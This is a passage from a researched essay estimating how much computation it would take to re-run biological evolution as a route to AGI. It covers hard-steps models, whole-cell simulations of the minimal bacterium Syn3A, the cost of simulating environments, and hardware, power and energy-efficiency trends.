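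If the hardest lock took a million years on average, successful attempts would look much the same, but there would be about 100 million times fewer of them. Timing can therefore help us estimate the number of hard steps, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how hard they are, and their difficulty determines how many runs a simulation would need.

The mathematics is simple if each step has a small, constant chance of happening once the previous one is complete. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* is then proportional to *t^n*. Among the planets that succeed before their habitable time *T* runs out, the steps fall like *n* points scattered at random along a line of length *T*. They divide it into *n* + 1 gaps with the same average length:

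**average gap = T ÷ (n + 1)**

The last gap is the time left over after intelligence appears. If the Earth has used 4.4 billion of its 5.5 billion years, the remaining fifth suggests about four hard steps. This estimate is rough, and seven steps are also quite possible, since the chance of finishing them in the first four-fifths of the available time is 0.8^7, or 21%, as Hanson calculated. Hundreds of hard steps are implausible because the last would almost always come just before the end.

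*Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) argues that the Earth may stay habitable for longer than researchers had thought, which implies proportionally fewer hard steps. If 2.2 billion years remained instead of 1.1 billion, the best guess for their number would fall from four to two. Even with fewer steps, intelligent life could still be extremely rare, because a single step can be arbitrarily improbable.

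The model also leaves out evolutionary dead ends. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a planet where nervous systems evolve quickly, but most designs can never lead to human-level intelligence, and the first to appear takes over and shuts out better ones. Such dead ends would lower the success rate without changing the timing on the planets that succeed. A simulated population could get stuck in the same way, and running it for longer wouldn't help.

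In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Daniel Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They propose that complex life couldn't evolve until the environment was suitable. Animals need oxygen, for instance, and the atmosphere had very little for most of the Earth's history. Once conditions allowed a change, it may have followed fairly reliably. Mills and colleagues claim that something like us was more predictable than Carter's model implies, though not that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable.

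They also dispute the usual evidence for hard steps, which is that changes such as the origin of eukaryotes seem to have happened only once. Other lineages may have made the same change but died out without leaving a trace. The first lineage to succeed may also have occupied the niche and kept others from following. Both explanations are plausible, and they make a single known origin weak evidence that a change was difficult, but they don't show that it was easy.

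If low oxygen caused the delay, a programmer could skip a billion years of waiting by supplying oxygen from the beginning. That wouldn't help if the delay was a wait for an extremely unlikely accident, as in Carter's model.

### What evolved more than once

Independent origins are better evidence than timing of how hard a trait is to evolve. The selection effect guarantees that our own ancestors passed every step needed to produce us, but not that any other lineage did. If a trait also evolved independently in another lineage, it was probably not very hard to evolve, at least on Earth.

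The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. It had a very primitive nervous system, but octopuses evolved large brains, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves, and a captive crow named Betty bent a wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated from our line about 100 million years ago, also use tools. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the path from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals is unlikely to contain an extremely hard step.

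The evidence is limited because all these animals inherited traits from a shared ancestor. Eyes evolved many times, for example, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which that ancestor already had. A lucky feature of the ancestor's nervous system could likewise have made intelligence easy to evolve in all its descendants. A crow's brain may also work in a way that could never scale up to human abilities.

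The earlier step to simple many-celled bodies happened independently at least two dozen times, so it seems easy once the right kinds of cell exist. But all known life shares one origin, and all eukaryotes descend from one ancestor. Convergent evolution therefore provides the least evidence about the stages that a simulation starting from single cells would have to pass first.

### A correction of up to six orders of magnitude

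Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's attempt to quantify this using Hanson's model of expanding alien civilisations, from *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). In the model, some civilisations spread quickly through space and prevent others from arising, which would explain why we appeared so early in the life of the universe. Its middle scenario has one such civilisation for every 10^20 planets and about six hard steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12 steps.

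A success rate of one in 10^20 seems to call for 10^20 runs. But repeating a short run is an inefficient way to get past hard steps, because each new run starts from nothing, while a longer run keeps the steps it has already completed. Since the chance of success grows as *t^n*, raising it by a factor of 10^20 requires a run that is only 10^(20/*n*) times as long:

| Hard steps | How much longer the run must be |
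|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 times |
| 3 | About 5 million times |
| 6 | About 2,200 times |
| 12 | About 46 times |

This assumes that the simulated planet stays habitable throughout, which a programmer can arrange. Within Hanson's range of 3 to 12 steps, the largest correction is between six and seven orders of magnitude. Erdil put it at no more than six, which raises the evolution anchor's total from 10^41 FLOP to as much as 10^47.

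Erdil also suggested that no correction might be needed. Hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart on average, while the abilities that distinguish human intelligence developed within about the last 10 million years, so those abilities probably include no hard step, or one at most. This argument helps only if the simulation can start with something like an ape, because one that starts with bacteria still has to get through all the earlier steps.

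As Ahuja and Schmidt note, the figures depend heavily on Hanson's model. The one-in-10^20 rate comes from a theory about aliens, which have never been observed, and the correction would be 10^20 instead of 10^6 if there were only one hard step. The number of runs needed could also be close to one if Mills and colleagues are right.

Making the 32,000-year run of one-second generations 2,200 times longer would extend it to about 70 million years. A larger population might give the same chance of success sooner. If each hard step is an accident that can happen to any organism, simulating 2,200 times as many organisms would raise that chance as much as simulating 2,200 times as many generations.

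## How closely must organisms and their surroundings be simulated?

The totals in the previous section differ by twenty orders of magnitude, largely because people counted different things. Anyone who builds a simulation must similarly choose how much detail to include. To find out whether an organism survives and reproduces, a computer could track every atom in its body or just look up a number, and how much computation a fitness evaluation takes depends mostly on that choice.

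Researchers have modelled the bacterium JCVI-syn3A, or Syn3A, at several levels of detail, which makes it useful for comparing how much computation each level requires. Biologists made it by removing genes from *Mycoplasma mycoides*, the lung bacterium mentioned earlier, until the cell had little more than it needs to grow and divide in a laboratory. It has 493 genes and 543,000 base pairs of DNA, about a tenth as much as *E. coli*, and it divides about every 105 minutes.

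### Following every atom

The most detailed practical method is molecular dynamics, which calculates the forces on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats. Each step covers about two femtoseconds (two millionths of a billionth of a second), because atoms vibrate so fast that longer steps give wrong answers.

A small Syn3A cell is about 400 nanometres across, and a ball of water that size contains about 3 billion atoms. Simulating the 105 minutes the cell takes to divide would require 3 × 10^18 steps. At a thousand steps per second, which would be very fast for so many atoms, the simulation would take 100 million years. If each atom needs 1,000 FLOP per step, it would use about 10^31 FLOP, half a million times as much as training GPT-4.

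Researchers use molecular dynamics to simulate short periods or small parts of a cell. *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* (2023) reports that the largest simulations at the time contained hundreds of millions of atoms. These included simulations of a virus particle and the membranes of a mitochondrion.

Treating small groups of atoms as single particles reduces the computation, but a whole cell is still hard to simulate. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* (2026) describes such a model of the Syn3A cell, with 7,193 proteins and 34,693 small molecules. To keep the computation manageable, its builders halved the cell's diameter, which reduced its volume to about an eighth of the real cell's.

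### Treating the cell as a set of reactions

A method that takes less computation leaves out the atoms inside a protein and tracks how many proteins of each kind there are and how often they react. An early model of this type simulated *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a parasite with 525 genes. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* describes how the model split the cell into 28 modules, such as metabolism and DNA repair, and solved each one separately for every second of the cell's life. Simulating one division took 10 hours on 128 processor cores, about as long as the real cell takes to divide.

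*Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) presents two models of the minimal cell Syn3A. The simpler one treats the cell's contents as perfectly mixed, so it doesn't track where anything is. It takes about 4 hours on ordinary processors to simulate a cell cycle of up to two hours. Of 207 cells simulated with this model, 33 stopped growing because they ran out of a molecule needed to take in sugar.

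The other model gives each large molecule a position, and two molecules can react only after they drift into contact. It includes more than 7,200 reactions and runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. One GPU took 8 to 10 hours to simulate 20 minutes, which is 24 to 30 times slower than a real cell. The simulations therefore covered only the first 20 minutes of the cell cycle, for eight cells, and left out growth and DNA replication.

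The mixed model relies on the spatial one for its estimates of how often molecules meet. It is also less accurate in places. For example, it gives the RNA copies of genes an average half-life of 3.4 minutes, while the spatial model gives just under 2 minutes, which matches measurements in a related bacterium.

*Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) extended the spatial model to the whole cell cycle, including growth, DNA replication and division. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, simulating chromosome replication nearly doubled the computing time until the team ran it on a separate GPU from the rest of the simulation. The length of the simulated cycle was, on average, within two minutes of the real one.

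The Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026) reports that fifty simulations used 15,000 GPU-hours on the Delta supercomputer, or 300 GPU-hours per cell. Each simulation took four to six days on two GPUs, which is 55 to 82 times slower than the real cell. Relative to a real cell, the new model runs slower than the 2022 version because the added processes took more computation than better hardware and software saved.

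### Bodies and programs

To simulate an animal, a programmer can leave out the chemistry and model only a body and the forces on it, as in the swimming filaments of *Microcosmos* and the humanoid robot of *InterEvolve*. A body like this can be tested in minutes or less, but it doesn't grow from an egg, digest food or repair itself.

Self-copying programs have no physical body, so simulating them takes far less computation. Based on figures from Moreno and colleagues, one processor running Avida produces about 200 million births a day, or 2.5 billion in 300 hours. In the same time, a GPU running the 2026 model would simulate one cell division.

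| Level of detail | Example | Computing time | Compared with life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms | Syn3A, estimated above | 100 million years per division | About 500 billion times slower |
| Molecules with positions | Syn3A, 2026 | 4 to 6 days per division on two GPUs | 55 to 82 times slower |
| Well-mixed molecules | Syn3A, 2022 | About 4 hours per cycle | About half as fast |
| Separate modules | *M. genitalium* | 10 hours per division on 128 cores | About the same |
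| Self-copying programs | Avida | About 200 million births a day on one processor | No living equivalent |

### Simulated bacteria against real ones

An evolution experiment needs many cells and many generations. In the long-running *E. coli* experiment mentioned earlier, started by the biologist Richard Lenski, each flask has an effective population of 30 million, and a thousand generations take about five and a half months.

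Suppose a laboratory tried to simulate a thousand generations of a much smaller population, a million Syn3A cells, using the 2026 model:

**1,000,000 cells × 1,000 generations × 300 GPU-hours = 3 × 10^11 GPU-hours**

This simulation would take one GPU 34 million years. With two million GPUs, two for each of its million cells, it would take about 16 years, at six days per generation. Even at one dollar per GPU-hour, it would cost $300 billion, and its population would still be only a thirtieth of that in one of Lenski's flasks.

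The difference in energy is even larger. In the 2022 model by Thornburg and colleagues, a young cell makes about 35,000 molecules of ATP, its chemical fuel, every second. At that rate, the ATP made in 105 minutes supplies roughly 2 × 10^−11 joules. A GPU drawing 300 watts for 300 hours uses about 3 × 10^8 joules, more than 10^19 times as much. This is an extreme case of the problem Ahuja and Schmidt raised about the energy needed to imitate a physical process.

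The well-mixed model would be much faster. If each of the million cells had its own computer, a thousand generations at 4 hours each would take 167 days, about as long as in Lenski's flasks. Living Syn3A cells dividing without a pause would finish in 73 days.

Simulating each distinct genome once and reusing the result for every cell that has it might also save work, but chance makes identical cells behave differently. In the well-mixed model, the time a cell took to double its surface area ranged from 88 to 112 minutes, which suggests a typical deviation of about 5%. Detecting a 1% advantage against that much noise would take about 200 runs of each variant. If one birth in a hundred carried a new mutation, a million births would produce 10,000 variants and require 2 million runs, twice as many as simulating every cell once. Reusing results would save work only if mutations were rarer or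 the experimenter ignored small advantages.

These calculations also assume that the simulated cells could evolve, but existing models have no general way to work out what a mutation does. Thornburg and colleagues took most of their reaction rates from decades of laboratory measurements, many of them on other bacteria. When measurements were missing or looked wrong, they used values from related species. They raised the number of copies of one enzyme from 227 to 775 to match its concentration in *E. coli*. If a mutation changed that enzyme's shape, the model could not calculate its new speed from the altered gene.

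Real minimal cells can evolve. Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of a minimal cell*, found that removing genes to make the minimal cell had cut the bacterium's fitness by more than half, and that it regained the lost fitness over 2,000 generations. At six days per generation, the 2026 model would take 33 years to simulate a single line of descent for that long. Even then, researchers couldn't use it to find the mutations responsible for the recovery unless they had specified what each mutation did.

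### The cost of the surroundings

A simulation of evolution also needs an environment for the organisms. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP includes the computation needed to simulate neurons but not the computation needed to simulate the environment that makes them fire. For instance, a program that learns the board game Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its neural network.

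Jennifer Lin made a similar criticism, which Ahuja and Schmidt summarise. Lin argued that rerunning evolution requires a complex environment, a wide range of possible brain designs, and some way to connect the brains to the environment, such as simulated senses and limbs. Lin thought the environment might take up a significant share of the total computation but did not estimate how much.

Sempere's two reference points were the video game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and a weather supercomputer capable of 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, for which Britain was paying £1.2 billion. Over the 10^16 seconds in Cotra's calculation, one copy of Minecraft would add 5 × 10^27 FLOP and the weather computer 6 × 10^32 FLOP, both negligible next to 10^41 FLOP.

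One copy of Minecraft cannot hold 10^21 animals, and a weather model doesn't include the grains of soil that a worm crawls between. The extra computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings depends on how many animals can share each simulated world. Simulating the neurons in Cotra's estimate takes 10^25 FLOP/s in total. The same amount of computation could run 2 × 10^13 copies of Minecraft, and each copy would have to hold 50 million animals.

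A commenter defending Cotra's estimate divided the budget by area instead. Spending 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s on the environment would leave the total at about 10^41 FLOP. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each 10-metre square would get nearly 10^12 FLOP/s, about as much as a good graphics card provides. That would probably be enough for large animals in a game-like landscape. But if 10^21 worms were spread evenly over the planet, each square would contain 200 million, and each worm's share would be only 4,000 FLOP/s.

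The commenter didn't think worms mattered much and proposed one graphics card for each human-sized creature, or about 10 billion in all. Giving every worm a modest card of 10^11 FLOP/s would raise the total to 10^48 FLOP. Sempere replied that things must be able to move between squares, and that the world must stay consistent even if the program simulates empty areas less often.

Cotra expected simulating the environment to take less computation than simulating the brains. She noted that programs that play video games take roughly as much computation as the games themselves, and that a larger program could still learn more from the same game. This is good evidence about training game-playing programs, but weaker evidence about a world in which millions of species eat, infect and shelter one another, because other organisms make up much of each organism's environment there.

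### The figure of 10^60

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* takes the objection further. It treats neurons as having no special status over the heart, the gut or the outside world, so its total, cited in the previous section, covers every atom. The post gives that total as 10^70 FLOP, but its inputs multiply to 10^60, the figure Ahuja and Schmidt list.

An estimate of 10^60 operations is much too low for simulating atoms. It allows one operation per atom per simulated second, while molecular dynamics takes about 5 × 10^14 steps per simulated second. At 1,000 FLOP per atom per step, the total would be nearly 10^78 FLOP. The post also counts only 10^44 atoms, about a thousandth of the number in the oceans, so its estimate leaves out most of the surroundings.

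The figure happens to be closer to the computation needed to simulate cells as sets of reactions. In ordinary single- or double-precision arithmetic, a data-centre GPU can perform roughly 10^13 FLOP/s, so 300 GPU-hours is about 10^19 FLOP. (Low-precision arithmetic, common in AI, can be many times faster.) Multiplying this by the 10^42 cells that may have lived gives 10^61 FLOP. This is only a rough guide, because the cell count could be a thousand times too high and most cells have far more genes than Syn3A.

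A simulation need not reproduce organisms and their surroundings in full physical detail. Shulman and Bostrom accept that complete physical accuracy would be infeasible, but they think the best environment for evolving intelligence is unlikely to be the one that copies nature most closely. A programmer could design a world that rewards abstract reasoning and problem-solving more than fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. When Shulman and Bostrom wrote, AI programs were already learning in very simple worlds, such as game tournaments and systems for proving theorems.

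They also considered giving simulated brains robot bodies in the real world, so that the physics of their bodies and surroundings wouldn't need to be simulated. But the robots would have to operate in real time, so repeating important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

### What a simple model rules out

A coarse model runs faster, but it determines in advance which new traits can evolve. In the wafer-scale experiments by Moreno and colleagues, each genome contained a number for its fitness, and evolution could only change that number. The filament creatures in *Microcosmos* can evolve new ways to swim, but they can't evolve a shell, because the program has no material for one. A simulated Syn3A cell can't start digesting a new sugar unless a programmer adds the reaction.

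Thornburg and colleagues gave their cell model back a gene for processing sugar that biologists had removed from the real cell, and the simulated cells that had been running out of fuel recovered. The team could add the enzyme's reaction because they already knew what the enzyme did. A simulation of evolution could not rely only on known reactions, because a protein can acquire a use that nobody has thought of.

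Simulating atoms would leave these possibilities open, since a new protein's behaviour would follow from the forces between its atoms, but it would run hundreds of billions of times slower than life. The whole-cell models are a poor compromise for studying evolution, because they run slower than real bacteria and still can't produce a new reaction. A model trained to predict a protein's behaviour from its gene might help. However, its training data would come from existing proteins, so its predictions would probably be least reliable for the most novel mutations.

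A simple model can still leave room for many outcomes. Programs made from a few basic instructions can in principle carry out any computation, so a world of self-copying programs leaves room for a wide range of new behaviour while using very little computing power. That behaviour would be in software, though, with no guarantee that anything like a cell or a body would evolve.

The detail needed depends on the goal. Repeating Earth's history would require realistic chemistry, because the first cells, photosynthesis and the cell nucleus all depended on what particular molecules could do. That means simulating atoms, or finding a shortcut that predicts the effects of new molecules equally well. Even then, small accidents would probably lead to animals different from Earth's.

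A simulation needs the least detail when its goal is to evolve intelligence. If Shulman and Bostrom are right, it could be enough to simulate a brain, a rough body and a well-chosen set of tasks, and the body might be unnecessary in an abstract world.

No one knows how detailed a simulation must be to evolve anything as complex as an animal. Its physics can be invented, but must be rich enough to keep producing new forms. Sempere proposed finding the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve, then calculating how much computation it would need. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on the first step and gave up. They also pointed out that we know the real Earth produced complex life but can only guess whether a smaller, simpler world would, so simplifying the world loses the main advantage of using evolution as a guide.

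## When would hardware reach these totals if its growth continued?

Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP is one of the lowest totals proposed for evolution. Completing it in a year would require a computer that runs at about 3 × 10^33 FLOP/s. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has as much computing power as 1.5 million H100s, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022. One H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s in the low-precision arithmetic common in AI, so the whole site could reach at most about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is 12.3 orders of magnitude below the required speed.

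How long hardware would take to close the gap depends on which measure of computing is growing. People use "exponential growth in computing" to describe at least five trends, one of which stopped about twenty years ago.

### Five trends under one name

Strictly, Moore's law is about the number of transistors on a chip. Nvidia's V100 chip of 2017 had 21 billion, and the H100 has 80 billion in almost the same area, a doubling every 2.6 years. The industry expects slower growth in future. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a 2022 roadmap in which the spacing between transistors' gates shrinks from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037. If transistors shrank by that ratio in both directions, the same area would hold only 1.6 times as many, unless chipmakers stacked them in layers.

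Buyers care more about operations per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar rose by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips. The average pace since 2016 is similar. Nvidia's GB300, on sale since 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as powerful, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

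Operations per joule have grown more slowly. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, finds that the efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled about every two years. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the efficiency of computers in general doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000 and every 2.7 years after that.

The speed of a single processor, or how fast it can carry out one step after another, has hardly improved since about 2005. TOP500 ranks the world's supercomputers twice a year, and the ten fastest in its *Highlights* (2026) have clock speeds between 1.55 and 3.1 billion cycles a second. The fastest, LineShine in Shenzhen, has the slowest clock of the ten but makes up for it with 13.8 million processor cores. Performance per AI chip still rises by 36% a year, which Rahman attributes in *The computational performance of machine learning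 hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* to better manufacturing, more transistors and designs specialised for AI.

The total amount of computing people buy is growing fastest. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Since a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing each year, spending must be growing by about two-thirds a year, which accounts for somewhat more than half of the growth. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the performance of the leading AI machines also grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. The number of chips per machine and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. The machines' hardware cost rose 1.9-fold a year, and their power use doubled each year.

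Scientific supercomputers have fallen behind this pace. The 500 machines on the TOP500 list had a combined speed of 15.0 × 10^18 FLOP/s in November 2025. A year later the total was 19.6 × 10^18, an increase of 31%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). Only 27 new machines joined the November 2026 list, the fewest since it began in 1993. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that TOP500 attributes the slowdown to AI companies buying so much hardware that memory and other parts have become hard to get, rather than to slower technical progress.

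### How long is the wait?

The arithmetic is simple:

**years to wait = orders of magnitude missing × years per order of magnitude**

If computing grows by a factor of *g* each year, it takes 1 ÷ log₁₀(*g*) years to grow by an order of magnitude. The table starts from Colossus 2, with 12.3 orders of magnitude to go. It includes the measured trends and three rates that earlier writers used. Mahoney assumed a tenfold gain every five years, Shulman and Bostrom reported a tenfold gain every 6.7 years for ordinary computers, and *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* assumed that the cost of computation halves every 2.5 years.

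| Trend | Growth per year | Years per factor of ten | Wait for 10^41 FLOP in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2.5 times | 2.5 | 31 years |
| Mahoney's assumption | 1.58 times | 5 | 62 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 5.8 | 71 years |
| Shulman and Bostrom's rate | 1.41 times | 6.7 | 83 years |
| AI chip performance per joule | 1.40 times | 6.8 | 84 years |
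| Performance per AI chip | 1.36 times | 7.5 | 92 years |
| *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* | 1.32 times | 8.3 | 102 years |
| 500 fastest supercomputers combined | 1.31 times | 8.6 | 106 years |

Shulman and Bostrom's growth rate, a factor of ten every 6.7 years, has been close to right. When they wrote in 2012, the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s. LineShine now runs at 2.2 × 10^18, a tenfold gain about every six years. They said that a century of growth at their rate would not close the gap they had calculated. It would have taken the K computer's speed to about 10^31 FLOP/s, the bottom of their published range, so the claim was only just true on their own figures. With the bottom of the range corrected to 10^34, a century of growth falls short by a factor of about 1,000.

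The 31-year wait in the first row is the least believable, because about half of that growth comes from buying more chips. In March 2025, the leading AI supercomputer had about $7 billion worth of hardware. If the cost kept rising 1.9-fold a year, by about 2040 a single machine would cost as much as the world economy produces in a year (roughly $110 trillion). That machine would still be 7.2 orders of magnitude short, and closing the gap with better chips would take another 42 years at the current growth in performance per dollar.

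Power would run out even sooner. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading machine of 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce, and they expect power to be the main constraint on further growth. The largest sites today use nearly one gigawatt. If that doubled every year for 31 years, a single machine would use about 12 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

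### Mahoney's date of 2080

Mahoney applies the same formula to a larger total, 10^50 operations, in a forecast that Yampolskiy quotes. If computing power grew tenfold every five years, the world's computers would match the biosphere's rate in about 2080 but could not perform all 10^50 operations in one year until about 2127.

So far, the world's computing power has kept to Mahoney's schedule. Growing at Mahoney's rate from 10^20 operations per second in 2015, it would reach 1.6 × 10^22 in 2026. ITPro reports that the largest known AI data centres together have the computing power of 15.8 million H100s, which is also about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s. The match is partly luck, since Mahoney's starting figure was rough and the ITPro count leaves out every other kind of computer. It is also largely due to the recent surge in spending. If growth slowed to the current rate of improvement in performance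 per dollar, the world's computers would match the biosphere's rate around 2089 and could repeat the total in one year around 2143.

An experimenter could start the run in 2080 and keep upgrading the hardware. With a tenfold gain every five years, the run would end in about 2126, whereas without upgrades it would take 3 billion years. Nearly all the computation would happen in the last few years, so someone who waited until 2127 and did the whole run in twelve months would finish only about two years later.

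### More processors don't make history pass faster

All these dates are based on the assumption that an operation is equally useful whenever and wherever a computer performs it. But each generation can be simulated only after the one before it, so the speed of a single processor also matters, and that speed has stopped following its earlier growth trend.

Clock speeds stopped rising because of heat. In 1974, Robert Dennard of IBM described how engineers could lower a transistor's voltage as they shrank it, so that it switched faster without making the chip hotter. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s, when voltages had become so low that transistors no longer switched off properly and current leaked through them. Chipmakers have since used extra transistors mainly to put more processors side by side. Moreno and Ofria (2020), in *Practical Steps Toward Indefinite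 Scalability*, conclude that until computing changes fundamentally, artificial life simulations can grow only by using such hardware.

The benefit of extra processors has a limit, known as Amdahl's law after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl. If a share *s* of a job has to run one step after another, then *N* processors speed the job up by a factor of

**1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)**

Suppose one processor takes 1,000 seconds to simulate a generation. One of those seconds is work that can't be split among processors, such as comparing every organism's score before choosing the parents, so *s* is 0.001. With 1,000 processors, a generation takes about two seconds. With a million, it takes 1.001 seconds, so a thousand times as much hardware only doubles the speed. No number of processors can bring the time below one second, and a trillion generations at one second each take 32,000 years.

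The law applies to a job of fixed size. An experimenter can use extra processors to simulate a larger population, but each generation still takes at least a second.

Cotra's total has the same problem. It covers about 10^16 seconds of animal life. Fitting that into one year leaves 3 nanoseconds to simulate each second, or five to ten clock cycles on the processors of the ten fastest supercomputers. Nerve cells respond to one another within milliseconds, so a simulation that followed them closely would need about a thousand steps per second of life, each depending on the last. Each step would have to finish in 3 trillionths of a second, the time light takes to travel about a millimetre. A run that allowed 3 nanoseconds per step would take 1,000 years.

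The dates in the table therefore apply only if an experimenter can substitute numbers for time, for example by simulating more animals over a shorter history. That might work for finding rare mutations, but it would leave less time for one adaptation to build on another. Avoiding this substitution would require clock speeds to start rising again, and we can't project a date for that from a trend that shows no growth.

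Processors also lose time waiting for one another. Moreno and colleagues tested this with a simulation of digital many-celled organisms, giving every processor the same number of cells. With 64 processors, each kept only 47% of the efficiency of a single processor when they had to stay in step, but 92% when they could carry on without waiting for messages from the others. However, nobody can exactly repeat a run in which processors don't wait. Not waiting can also distort selection, because programs may lose out to others just because they take longer to evaluate.

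### Moving data

Advertised speeds measure arithmetic, but a processor can't add two numbers until they arrive from memory. TOP500 publishes two tests that show how much this can slow a machine. In the main one, which solves a large set of equations and reuses each number many times, LineShine reaches 2,198 × 10^15 FLOP/s. In the other, called HPCG, it spends far more of its time fetching data and reaches 22 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is 1% of the first result but still the best HPCG score in the world.

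A simulation of many creatures moving around and meeting one another would probably resemble the second test more than the first. If it ran at 1% of the advertised speed, the gap would grow by two orders of magnitude, adding 13 years to the wait at Shulman and Bostrom's rate.

Moving data also uses energy. In the figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^−15 joules), and reading one bit from a chip's external memory takes about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses over 500 times as much energy as an operation on it. Smaller transistors won't fix this, because the energy goes mostly into charging wires, and the charge a given length of wire holds at a given voltage barely changed between 2007 and 2022.

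Designers can put memory beside each processor, but only a small amount. The chip that Moreno and colleagues used has 880,000 processors with 48 kilobytes each. It ran 226 million agents, or about 257 per processor, so each agent could have had at most 187 bytes. The genome of the minimal cell Syn3A takes up 136 kilobytes at two bits per base pair, nearly three times one processor's memory.

### The energy for 10^41 FLOP

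An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. If we round that to 10^12, the evolution anchor's total would take 10^29 joules. The Earth receives about 5.5 × 10^24 joules of sunlight each year, so the run would use as much energy as 18,000 years of sunlight.

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that they would use 1,000 a year by 2030. A thousand terawatt-hours is 3.6 × 10^18 joules. If the data centres of 2030 used all their electricity to simulate evolution at today's efficiency, the simulation would take 28 billion years, about twice the age of the universe.

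Computing's energy use could keep growing for a while, since it is still a tiny share of the energy available. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) describes a calculation by the astrophysicist Gregory Laughlin and colleagues, who put that share at two ten-millionths of the sunlight reaching Earth. They found that if computing kept growing exponentially, in roughly a century it would need more power than the whole biosphere. But a one-year run would need 18,000 times more power than all the sunlight on Earth provides, so most of the improvement would have to come from more efficient chips.

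Ho and colleagues estimated how much more efficient today's kind of chip can become. They added up the energy needed to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them, using the most favourable values they thought achievable. For example, they assumed that an operation on 4-bit numbers, the least precise kind they considered, would need between 30 and 3,000 transistor switches. Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10^15 such operations per joule, uncertain by about a factor of five either way. Energy per operation rises roughly with the square of the number of bits, so the limit for 16-bit arithmetic is about 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency.

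At 40% a year, chips would use up a 207-fold improvement in about 16 years. Counting from the H100's release, that would be around 2038, long before most of the dates in the table. The total of 10^41 FLOP would then take the following amounts of energy:

| Efficiency | Energy for 10^41 FLOP | In years of the Earth's sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 FLOP per joule, roughly today's AI chips | 10^29 joules | 18,000 |
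| Estimated limit, 16-bit arithmetic | 3.4 × 10^26 joules | 63 |
| Estimated limit, 4-bit arithmetic | 2.1 × 10^25 joules | 4 |

So a one-year run would need more energy than the Earth receives from the Sun in a year, even with the best conventional chips and the lowest-precision arithmetic. If the chips' true efficiency limit were five times the central estimate, the run would still need about three-quarters of that energy.

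The cost of electricity also sets a limit, although the chip is the main expense today. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cheaper chips wouldn't reduce the cost of electricity. At that electricity price, and at the estimated limit of energy efficiency for 16-bit arithmetic, the electricity for 10^41 FLOP would cost about $10^19, or nearly 90,000 years of the world's economic output.

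### Could new hardware get around the limits?

An optimist can reply that these limits apply to only one technology. Efficiency kept doubling between 1946 and 2000 as computers moved from vacuum tubes to separate transistors and then to integrated circuits, so a 1950 forecast for 1970 based on the limits of vacuum tubes would have been badly wrong. Ho and colleagues exclude several possible successors from their estimate, including chips that carry signals as light, chips that compute inside their memory, and reversible circuits.

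Physics allows more efficient hardware. If one FLOP erases 100 to 1,000 bits, as Erdil assumed, then 10^41 FLOP at the Landauer limit would take as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in 2 to 20 days. That is less than a thousandth of the energy 16-bit chips would use at their estimated limit.

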